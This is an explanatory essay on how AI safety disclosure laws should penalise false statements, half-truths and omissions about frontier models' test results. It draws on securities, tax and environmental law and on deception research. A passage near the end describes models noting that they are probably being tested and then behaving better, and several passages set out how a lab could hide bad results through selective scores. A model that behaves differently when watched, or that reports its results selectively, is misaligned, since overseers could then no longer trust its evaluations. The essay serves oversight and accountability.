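# Penalties for False and Missing Disclosures in AI Oversight

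## AI safety disclosures and the ways they can fail

AI safety disclosures are documents in which companies that build advanced AI models report what dangers they looked for, what they found and what they did about it. Some go to the public and others to a government office. Large developers published them voluntarily for several years. In September 2025 California passed a law making them compulsory, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Whoever sets the penalties in such a law has to decide whether a developer that hides a bad test result by lying should be penalized differently from one that hides it by saying nothing. Legislators have already faced this question in securities, tax and environmental law.

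A report that falsely denies a result and one that silently omits it leave an official with the same wrong belief about the model, though most people would probably say at first that lying is worse than keeping quiet. An official who receives no report at least knows that something is missing.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

The other two states largely copied the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53. Under it, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute,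 in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a standing account of how it assesses and manages risk. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would treat a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and its use of outside assessors. The framework need not contain any test results, but the developer must comply with what it wrote.

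Results belong in the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to include only basic information (release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact them). A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators took part. It can put all this in a model card or system card, the document that companies already publish with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. The word "summaries" gives the developer considerable discretion. Because any summary leaves things out, honest developers omit information as well as dishonest ones, and readers can't see what was omitted.

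Other disclosures go to the state in confidence. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, released or not. Developers file both the incident reports and the summaries through a portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

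New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same documents. Developers send the confidential ones to an office within the Department of Financial Services and ordinarily have 72 hours to report an incident. The law starts on 1 January 2027, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted much the same core, but its framework duty begins a year later, in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill behind that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, added a yearly audit, which California lacks, by an independent third party who may see the unredacted material. In the European Union, developers that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models send a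 comparable report to the European Commission's AI Office.

### Why outsiders depend on the developer's word

Nearly everything in these documents comes from the developer, as California's legislators intended. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because the companies hold much of the expertise. Government bodies are then responsible for checking the companies' claims.

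*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nobody has a routine means of checking disclosures, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group opposed the law as a national model and had reason to stress its weak points, but the statute supports this criticism. SB 53 protects employees who report violations but does not require audits.

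An outsider can also learn little from a score alone. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of the information third parties need to judge a chemical or biological test. Researchers developed the checklist with people from government, academia and AI companies. The comparison was partly meant to find where fuller reporting would noticeably help readers.

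### What a dangerous-capability evaluation produces

Developers have the strongest incentive to hide results from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help someone do serious harm. In biology, testers may ask the model questions, give it a long design task, or have specialists use it and rate how much it helped. The developer sets a threshold above which it will treat a score as a warning, so a model "passes" by scoring below it.

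Real results can be mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the company has since released Claude Mythos 5.2) reported several biology tests. On two long virology tasks, which involve designing a process for acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the warning threshold of 0.80. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test was to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. The model met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens, and would have needed to do so for all 10 to reach even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

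Anthropic also had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another rated its help 0.

Someone has to judge what the evidence shows. Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and applied the matching safeguards, but conceded that it is hard to be sure. It had run most of the card's evaluations in-house. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined the separate finding that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. They urged the company to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

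A set of results like this lets a developer choose which ones to publish. If Anthropic had published only the DNA-screening score, its disclosure could have been entirely true and still made the model look much safer. Developers also choose the test conditions. Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer will score below its real ability. Developers may also drop a test for innocent reasons. Anthropic has announced that it plans to retire the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically. Without that notice, a reader of the next card could not tell whether Anthropic had retired the test or hidden a bad result.

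### A fictional lab with seven choices

Suppose a large frontier developer, the lab, has a framework that lists biological weapons among the risks it will assess. Shortly before release, one evaluation shows that its new model gives serious help with making such a weapon, although the model passes several weaker tests. The result is material, meaning important enough to change what a reasonable reader of the report would conclude or do. Reporting it would delay the release, which would cost the lab $20 million. The lab could respond in any of the first six ways below. In the seventh, it never ran the test, so it has no result to report.

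| | What the lab does | What an outsider can see | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports the result in full | The result | None |
| 2 | Denies the result | An assurance that looks like any other | False statement |
| 3 | Reports only the weaker tests that the model passed | True results that give a wrong impression | Half-truth |
| 4 | Publishes a report with no biology section | The gap | Missing document (a required part) |
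| 5 | Publishes no report | A released model without a report | Missing document (the whole) |
| 6 | Reports everything except this one result | A report that looks complete | Withheld fact |
| 7 | Never runs the test | No sign of what the test would have found | Failure to test |

Developers do sometimes report in full. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

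A false statement is a claim that is untrue when made. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. For example, a lab tells a half-truth if it presents results from only its weaker tests as its assessment of biological risk, because readers will assume that it found nothing worse.

A missing document is a required report, or a required part of one, that anyone can see is absent, though seeing this may take a little work. The lab's missing biology section is noticeable because its public framework lists biology as a risk to assess, and a missing report is noticeable because the model is already in use. A missing confidential filing is harder to notice, because an official who has never heard of an incident will not know that nobody reported it. The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness. They cover "any assessment" of internal use, so a quarter with no reported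 assessments may mean that the developer hid one or that it made none.

A withheld fact is something the developer knows but does not report, leaving no sign that anything is missing. A lawful redaction differs because readers can see that something was removed and ask about it. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the original for five years. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic account of the dangers across its models, in redacted form with a section on the scope of the redactions.

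Withholding a fact easily becomes telling a half-truth. If a lab leaves out a bad result but still writes that its biology testing was reassuring, the omission makes that statement misleading. It is a pure omission only if it makes no other statement in the report misleading, which may be hard to achieve in a long system card that gives an overall verdict on each kind of risk.

Not testing differs from all of these because the lab has no result to hide. It can be reasonable. Anthropic's card, for example, allows for skipping expensive work, such as trials of how much a model helps human users, on models that do not advance the frontier. But a lab can also skip tests so that it never has anything to report, and its report may look the same in both cases.

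### Penalties, duties and states of mind

A civil penalty is money that a government recovers without a criminal conviction, often through a lawsuit. In the United States, the government usually has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred. A criminal penalty follows a prosecution, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can include prison for the people responsible as well as a fine for the company. SB 53 itself provides only for civil penalties, with a cap, or maximum, of $1 million per violation, which is one-twentieth of what the delay would cost the lab.

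Withholding a fact is generally unlawful only if the lab has a duty to disclose it. That duty may come from a statute that requires a report or from an earlier statement that the lab now needs to complete. Lying to people who rely on a report can be unlawful even without such a duty. An enforcer who suspects that a lab withheld a fact must therefore first show that the lab had to report it, a step that isn't always needed when the lab has made a false denial. Under SB 53, a large developer's transparency report covers assessments conducted under its framework, so a lab that got a damaging result from informal research might argue that it did not have to report it.

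The law also grades violations by state of mind. Suppose the lab publishes a wrong figure for its biology test. If an employee copied the wrong row despite sensible checks, it was an honest mistake. If the lab had no checks, it was negligent. If managers had heard that the figure was doubtful and published it without checking, they were reckless. Publishing it knowing that it was wrong is more serious, and publishing it with the intent to deceive is more serious still. The more culpable the state of mind a law requires, the harder a violation is to prove, because the evidence of what people knew is inside the company.

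New York's original act, as the National Law Review summarised it, barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions. The amended text drops that word and, like SB 53, bars materially false or misleading statements unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that published a wrong figure through carelessness would not have broken the original rule, but it probably would break the amended one if the error is material, since a figure that nobody checked is hard to call reasonable.

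## False statements, half-truths and omissions

Someone who leaves out a fact may be liable for a half-truth but not for a pure omission. The leading U.S. authority on the difference is the Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business whose terminals stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

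An investor, Moab Partners, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main American rule against securities fraud. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements of material fact, and it forbids leaving out a material fact if the "statements made" are misleading without it. A separate regulation, Item 303, requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue or income. Moab argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303 and that this was enough for a fraud claim. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that anyone who sues under Rule 10b-5(b) over an omission has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

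The Court defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning, and a half-truth as a statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. It reasoned mainly from the wording of Rule 10b-5(b), since nobody can judge whether a statement needed more facts without first identifying the statement. It also pointed to Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements companies file before selling shares to the public. Section 11 expressly creates liability for omitting a fact that the law required the company to state, and Rule 10b-5(b) has no such wording.

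Moab replied, reasonably, that investors know the law requires companies to report such trends, so they will take a filing that mentions none as an assurance that there are none. The Court rejected this argument because accepting it would have turned a rule about fraud into a rule about disclosure. Readers of AI safety reports are in much the same position as Macquarie's investors. Someone who knows that California requires a summary of test results will take the absence of a bad result as good news. Under a law worded like Rule 10b-5(b), that inference alone would not make the developer liable.

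The decision applies only to private lawsuits under one clause of one rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce Item 303 directly, and investors can still sue if a breach of Item 303 makes something the company said a half-truth. The Court did not say how to tell when a true statement is misleading.

The words "special significance" allow for silence that communicates something. Suppose a lab promises to announce any model that crosses its biological-weapons threshold, then releases such a model without announcing that it crossed the threshold. Because of the promise, the silence implies that the model did not cross it, and a court could reasonably treat the promise and the silence together as a half-truth.

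### Opinions that imply a basis

Safety reports contain many opinions, such as "we believe that this model does not materially raise the risk of a biological attack". The Supreme Court dealt with statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued, alleging that it had taken kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued too.

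The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that an opinion can still create liability if the company did not sincerely hold it, or if the company left out material facts about what it had checked or knew and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The company may honestly believe this, but investors would assume that somebody had looked into it.

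A company does not have to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion, because readers know that people form opinions by weighing mixed evidence. The Court thought that investors would not necessarily be misled if a company did not mention one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved. By the same reasoning, a lab could probably leave out one tester's dissent from a well-supported verdict. That omission would be harder to defend if the dissenter were the team's only biologist.

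### Which missing facts are material

All of these rules apply only to material facts. The Supreme Court set the usual test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders need to know before they vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that disclosing it would probably have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower standard that covered any fact a shareholder *might* consider important, because under it companies would protect themselves by overwhelming readers with trivial information.

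*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the test to Rule 10b-5. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. Because merger talks may fail, the Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. A test result that only slightly raises the chance of a catastrophic event could therefore still be material, because the harm would be so large. A developer could answer that nearly every odd test result would then be material, and its report would fill with the trivia that *TSC* tried to keep out.

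*Basic* also says that silence, including a reply of "no comment", is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless there is a duty to disclose. The company could therefore have lawfully kept its talks secret by declining to discuss them. A lab legally required to summarize its results does not have that choice.

### Concealment as a crime

A person who knowingly lies to the federal government about a material fact commits a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, even when not under oath. The same statute punishes concealing a material fact, but only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) that this duty must come from a specific disclosure requirement.

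In 2002 David Safavian, a senior official at the agency that manages federal property, asked its ethics office whether he could accept a free flight to Scotland for a golf trip. He wrote that his host, the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, had no business before the agency. He did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two of its properties. A jury convicted Safavian of concealing this help, but an appeals court reversed the conviction because asking for ethics advice was voluntary and the general standards of conduct for federal employees did not specify which facts he had to disclose. Earlier courts had found a duty to disclose only where a specific rule required specific information, partly because people are entitled to fair warning of what is criminal.

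Prosecutors also argued that anyone who starts speaking to the government must disclose everything relevant. The court refused to make people choose "between saying everything and saying nothing". A half-truth is therefore harder to punish as concealment under section 1001 than as fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page, *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*, says section 1001 covers half-truths "if there is a duty to speak the truth".

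Safavian also argued that among government contractors, "business" with the agency means having a contract, and Abramoff had none. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial on the false-statement charges because the trial judge had excluded an expert who would have supported this reading. If Safavian had meant the word that way, his statement was literally true and he had a complete defence. Many words in safety reports are ambiguous in the same way. A lab might write that its model gave "no significant uplift", where uplift is the extra help a person gets from the model compared with other resources. To a statistician, "significant" means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the difference, so the sentence could easily be true of a trial with ten participants even if the model helped them a lot. Most readers would take the sentence to mean that the model hardly helped.

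Silence is much riskier in response to a specific question. In *USA vs Gregory Craig* (2019), a federal judge allowed prosecutors to charge a lawyer with concealing his public relations work for Ukraine. A statute on foreign agents and its forms specified what he had to reveal, and officials had asked him focused questions about it. A jury acquitted him, but Orrick's *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) still advised companies to check voluntary disclosures to the government closely for missing information. *United States v. Nicholas Beyer* (2022) concerned a man who had not disclosed on a government form that he received disability benefits for depression. The Ninth Circuit repeated its earlier view that silence in answer to a specific question is "akin to an affirmative misrepresentation".

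Section 1001 covers only federal matters, so it would not ordinarily apply to a report that a lab files with California. But the same point applies to any official who designs a reporting form. A lab that leaves out signs that its model recognized a test can say that a general request for "summaries" did not cover them. It could not say this if the form included the question "Did the model show signs of recognizing any test?"

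### Is lying worse than keeping quiet?

The case for punishing lies most heavily usually rests on a moral argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Lying is worse than misleading someone with true statements.
2. Misleading someone with true statements is worse than staying silent.
3. Penalties should be heavier for more blameworthy conduct.
4. So a false denial should cost a lab more than a half-truth, and a half-truth more than a withheld fact.

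Every premise is open to dispute, and the experiments on how people judge deception support the argument less than one might expect.

Criminal law already distinguishes lying from misleading in some places. In *Bronston* (1973), a film producer was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had one himself. As the chapter *Lies, deception, and bullshit in law* recounts, the Supreme Court unanimously held that he had not committed perjury, because he had deceived without lying and it was up to his questioner to uncover the deception. Green's article *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying* contrasts this with fraud, which requires only deceptive conduct or speech, not a literally false assertion.

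*Bronston* makes sense in a courtroom, where a lawyer who hears an evasive answer can ask again. The reader of a system card cannot, so this reason for leniency mostly disappears when a developer publishes a half-truth. Another reason for limiting a crime to literal falsehoods is practical. In *The Whole Truth?*, López (2023) warns that linguists do not yet understand interpretation well enough to predict the effects of extending perjury to misleading statements.

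Philosophers disagree about whether lying is morally worse than misleading someone with true statements. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, argues that it is, because words have meanings only if speakers follow a convention of truthfulness. A liar benefits from the convention while breaking it, which is unfair to everyone else, whereas a person who misleads with true statements keeps to it. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying if everything else is the same. She discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor for news of her son. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but has since learned that he died. The doctor can say "He's fine", which is a lie, or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true. In both cases the doctor has the same motive and the woman ends up with the same false belief.

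Berstler may be right that the liar commits an extra wrong, but it is a wrong against speakers in general. A disclosure law exists to protect the people who rely on a particular report, and they are no better off if the report misleads them with true statements instead of false ones.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could tell the truth or lie that it never had. The others could tell the truth or palter, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Of those offered the palter, 71% chose to mislead, against 55% of those offered the lie, even though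 lying gave an 80% chance of a sale and paltering only 60%.

The people who were misled took a different view. In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each negotiated to sell a property that would be worth far more if the buyer developed it commercially. The buyers were trained assistants who intended to do so. They either admitted this, denied it, or paltered by saying that they had only developed residential property before.

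| What the buyer did | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Average price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty once sellers knew the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant. The liars scored slightly worse for honesty, so people may see a difference that the experiment was too small to detect. But any such gap is much smaller than the one between either group and the honest buyers. In another experiment, with 258 people, those who imagined being the paltering seller rated themselves 3.42 out of 7 for ethics, while those who imagined being the deceived buyer gave the seller 2.49.

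Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives. About half (52%) said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied. The survey warrants more caution than the experiments. Other researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors said that she helped collect data for the survey but not for the rest of the paper, and the fourth did not know.

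Paltering looks much better to the person doing it than to the person it deceives. If a legislature sets a lower penalty for half-truths because they feel less dishonest, it is adopting the deceiver's view.

**Speaking and staying silent.** *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) reports the classic experiments on omissions. The researchers asked 57 students to judge characters who either caused harm or let the same harm happen. In one story, Ellen wants to protect Lyle, who caused a car accident she saw. She either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or tells them nothing. In the other story, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing as his opponent orders it.

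In Ellen's case, 39 of the 57 students (68%) judged silence less immoral than lying, and none judged it worse. In John's case, 37 (65%) judged saying nothing less immoral than recommending the dressing. When the students acted as a jury in John's case, 34 would have made him pay more for the recommendation than for the silence, 14 would have made him pay the same for both, and none would have made him pay more for the silence. The researchers call this pattern omission bias.

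A follow-up with 36 people produced a smaller effect. This time, Ellen was about to lie when she heard the police reach the wrong conclusion on their own, so she kept quiet. Of the 33 people who agreed that her intention was the same whether she spoke or not, only 5 judged lying worse than keeping quiet. For John, the figure was 10 of 33. The researchers had also changed other details, so the clearer intention may not explain the whole drop.

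Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the original experiment with 313 people, each of whom saw only one version of each story. Those who read about the harmful act judged it more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation (a moderate difference), and thought the character had intended the harm more. In Ellen's case, the two groups differed more on intention than on immorality. People may therefore condemn a lie partly because of what it seems to reveal about the liar's intentions. If an investigator already has emails showing that a lab withheld a result to deceive, a lie would add little to the evidence of intent.

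Even if most people do blame liars more, it doesn't follow that the law should penalize them more. A *Book Review* (2006) of Green's later book on white-collar crime similarly objects that his account of moral wrongdoing describes what society's attitudes are, not what they should be. Spranca and colleagues think that acts and omissions are morally equivalent if the intentions are the same, but they allow that people might make better judgments overall by sticking to the distinction than by reasoning through each case.

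The intuition probably explains the law better than it justifies it. There are good reasons to go easier on omissions in general. People often leave things out through ignorance or for lack of space, and *Safavian* shows how unfair it can be to punish someone for omitting a fact that no rule told them to disclose. These reasons carry little weight when a law names the fact and a lab that knows it leaves it out to mislead. A legislature might still want to punish false statements more heavily for other reasons, such as the effect on developers' incentives, but it would need to argue for those reasons separately.

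### Applying the categories to evaluation reports

Suppose a lab says "We found no evidence of uplift" after asking its model 50 questions once each, with no tools, and the model refused most of them. The statement is true, but the test result depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, for example by removing its safeguards, giving it tools or letting it try many times. Readers will assume that the lab made a serious attempt at this. Like the company in *Omnicare* that never asked a lawyer, the lab has implied a basis that it lacks, so the statement is a half-truth. If the lab described the test accurately, the statement would be fair, though the result would be weak evidence. If an earlier and better test had shown uplift, the statement would be false.

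*The best of several scores.* In a dangerous-capability test, the most flattering score is usually the lowest. Suppose a lab runs a biology test five times against a warning threshold of 0.80 and gets 0.62, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.85. "The model scored 0.62, below our threshold" is a half-truth because it omits the two runs above the threshold, which a reader would want to know about. "The model averaged 0.62" would be false, since the average is 0.77. Reporting only the average is more defensible, but it still leaves out the two high runs. Whether they are material depends on what the threshold is for. If a single success could help someone make a weapon, the highest score may matter more than the average.

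*A sign that the model recognized the test.* Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be under evaluation, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose a lab reports that its model never tried to deceive its users in 1,000 trials, but omits that in 300 of them the model wrote that it was probably being tested. The report is true, but it leaves out a strong reason to doubt that the result will hold after release. If the lab presents the trials as evidence of how the model will behave, the report is a half-truth. If the model had written this in only 2 trials, the omission would probably not be material.

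A labelled redaction, such as a black bar marked "details of a pathogen removed for security", is neither a false statement nor a half-truth as long as the label is accurate and the surrounding text would still be fair if readers could see what is under the bar. If the report says that the model passed every test and the bar covers a failed one, that statement is false and the redaction only hides the proof. A "trade secret" label is also false if the lab's only reason for the redaction was embarrassment.

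Most doubtful evaluation reports are likely to be half-truths. Lying about a score is risky, because the lab's own records contradict the lie and several employees will know it is false. The car-selling experiment also suggests that many people who want to deceive would rather do it with true statements, even when lying would pay better. A pure omission is difficult in a system card, because a serious result that the lab leaves out will usually undermine one of the card's verdicts.

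An omission creates a half-truth only if it bears on something the lab actually said. Withholding a bad result on hacking undermines a statement that the model's overall risk is low, but it does not make an accurate paragraph about biology misleading. A lab that reported each test separately and gave no overall verdict could therefore withhold more without telling a half-truth.

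## Penalties for false and missing filings in securities, tax and environmental law

Disclosure laws usually punish lying more heavily than failing to file a document, such as an annual report. They often don't punish lying more heavily than withholding a fact, and if the fact concerns a danger to other people, they may punish withholding it as heavily as lying, or more heavily.

The table compares the maximum penalties for a first offence under several laws. The Securities Act governs the documents companies file to sell securities to the public, and the Exchange Act governs most of what they file afterwards. The amounts for securities violations come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). The SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) kept them in force because a government shutdown in late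 2025 left officials without the price data they needed for the next increase.

| Law and type of penalty | False statement | Silence | Heavier maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, prison | 20 years | 20 years if wilful, but only $698 a day for some companies' missing reports | False statement, for those reports only |
| Exchange Act, civil penalty on a company for each violation | $118,225, $591,127 or $1,182,251, depending on intent and harm | The same | Neither |
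| Securities Act, prison | 5 years | 5 years for omitting a required fact | Neither |
| U.S. income tax, civil | 20% of the unpaid tax if careless, 75% if fraudulent | 25% for ordinary non-filing, 75% if fraudulent | Silence in ordinary cases, neither in fraud |
| U.S. income tax, prison | 3 years for a false return | 1 year for not filing | False statement |
| UK tax, civil | 30%, 70% or 100% of the lost tax | The same | Neither |
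| Clean Water Act, prison | 2 years | 5 years for an unreported spill | Silence |
| Clean Air Act, prison | 2 years | 2 years | Neither |

The table mostly leaves out criminal fines because a general federal sentencing law lets judges exceed many of the amounts in older statutes. Prison terms better indicate how seriously Congress took each offence.

### False filings and missing filings under the Exchange Act

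Section 32 of the Exchange Act sets heavier penalties for false filings than for some missing ones. Under section 32(a), a person who wilfully and knowingly makes a false or misleading statement about a material fact in a required filing faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. A company faces a fine of up to $25 million. Under section 32(b), a company that fails to file certain reports forfeits $698 for each day of delay (originally $100), and this replaces any criminal penalty for the failure. A company that went a full year without filing a report would forfeit about $255,000.

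Much of this gap arose because Congress repeatedly raised the maximum prison sentence under section 32(a) but never amended the $100 daily forfeit. The maximum sentence was two years when Congress added the forfeit in 1936, and it rose to five years in 1975, ten in 1988 and twenty in 2002. The forfeit has increased only through inflation adjustments.

The contrast is also narrower than it looks, because the daily forfeit applies only to companies that have to report because they once sold securities through a registered offering, typically ones without a stock exchange listing. For everyone else, section 32(a) punishes any wilful violation of the Act, with the same 20-year maximum, so an executive of a listed company who deliberately withheld its annual report could in principle face as long a sentence as one who falsified it.

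The SEC can do more than impose a small fine when a company stops reporting. It can also revoke the registration of the company's shares, after which brokers may no longer trade them. The SEC can do this because it knows which reports have not arrived, but it has no equivalent response when it does not know that a fact is missing.

Most SEC cases are civil. Penalties under section 21B (*Civil remedies in administrative proceedings* in the U.S. Code) depend on state of mind and harm. The basic maximum for a company is $118,225 for each "act or omission". It rises to $591,127 if the violation involved fraud, deceit, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement, and to $1,182,251 if the violation also caused others substantial losses or created a significant risk of them.

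A company that deliberately ignores a filing deadline therefore qualifies for the middle tier even though it has filed nothing, while one that files a wrong figure by honest mistake stays in the lowest. Section 21B also sets the same maximum penalty for omitting a required material fact from a report as for making a false statement in one. The Exchange Act's civil penalties thus depend on whether a violation was deliberate, and hardly on whether the company made a false statement or failed to disclose something.

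### What late filers pay in practice

Maximum penalties are a poor guide to what offenders pay, and recent cases under one reporting rule suggest that late filers usually pay little. Section 13(d) of the Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of certain shares to disclose the stake, so that other investors know someone may be gaining control. The SEC (2026) calls it a strict liability statute, meaning that a late filer violates it even without intending to.

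*SEC Announces Trio of Settlements in Beneficial Ownership Cases* (Halloran, 2026) describes three settlements the SEC announced under this rule in May 2026. MCB Acquisitions Manager filed about two weeks late and agreed to pay $75,000. ACM-CPC filed on time but left out its plan to change the other company's board of directors, and agreed to pay $100,000. The larger penalty for the omission is the opposite of what one would expect if the SEC cared only about whether a form had arrived, though two settlements can't establish a pattern.

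The third settlement concerned Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shares in 2022. According to the SEC, a trust that Musk controls passed the 5% threshold and disclosed this 11 days late. Twitter's share price rose more than 27% once the filing became public. The SEC alleged that Musk bought $500 million of shares after the deadline and saved $150 million because the sellers did not know about his stake (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*).

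The trust agreed to pay $1.5 million, or 1% of the alleged saving. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement in July 2026 despite "significant misgivings". Gerut reports that the SEC had dropped its demand for the $150 million, explaining that it had not historically recovered such gains in cases of this type. The SEC also told the judge that no penalty for this type of violation had ever been larger.

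The $1.5 million penalty was low more because of the SEC's practice than because of the statute. In a court case like this one, the law lets the SEC seek a civil penalty as large as the offender's gain, even without proof of fraud. But the amount was roughly in line with earlier cases. In a September 2024 sweep of late filers, companies and other entities paid between $40,000 and $750,000, and individuals paid between $10,000 and $200,000, according to Winston & Strawn.

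Musk also faced a case over two posts he made during the same takeover, which questioned how many of Twitter's accounts were fake. In March 2026 a jury found that he had defrauded Twitter's investors with them. Reuters' *US judge rejects Elon Musk’s bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the investors put the damages at about $2.5 billion. In July the judge upheld the verdict for one post and set it aside for the other, because the market had not reacted to that post. Musk has appealed. The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026) reports his argument that nothing tied the 9.7% fall in the share price to any material falsehood in the remaining post.

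The $1.5 million penalty for a late filing is better compared with the alleged gain from filing late than with the $2.5 billion in damages for a false statement, because damages compensate investors for their losses while the penalty goes to the government. Someone who expected to save $150 million by filing late, and to pay $1.5 million for it, would have had a strong financial reason to do so. Shareholders have separately sued Musk over the late filing, so it may cost him more than the penalty.

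### Offering documents and Section 11

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a buyer can sue over a false statement, a half-truth or the omission of a required fact in a registration statement, and the liability is the same for all three. This is the clearest counterexample in securities law to the usual claim that the law treats false and missing disclosures differently. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court contrasted Section 11 with the anti-fraud rule.

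A buyer suing under Section 11 also has less to prove than someone suing for fraud, who normally has to prove that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, and that investors relied on what it said. The Section 11 buyer does not have to prove intent and usually does not have to prove reliance. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and underwriters, but not the company, can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe that the document was accurate and complete.

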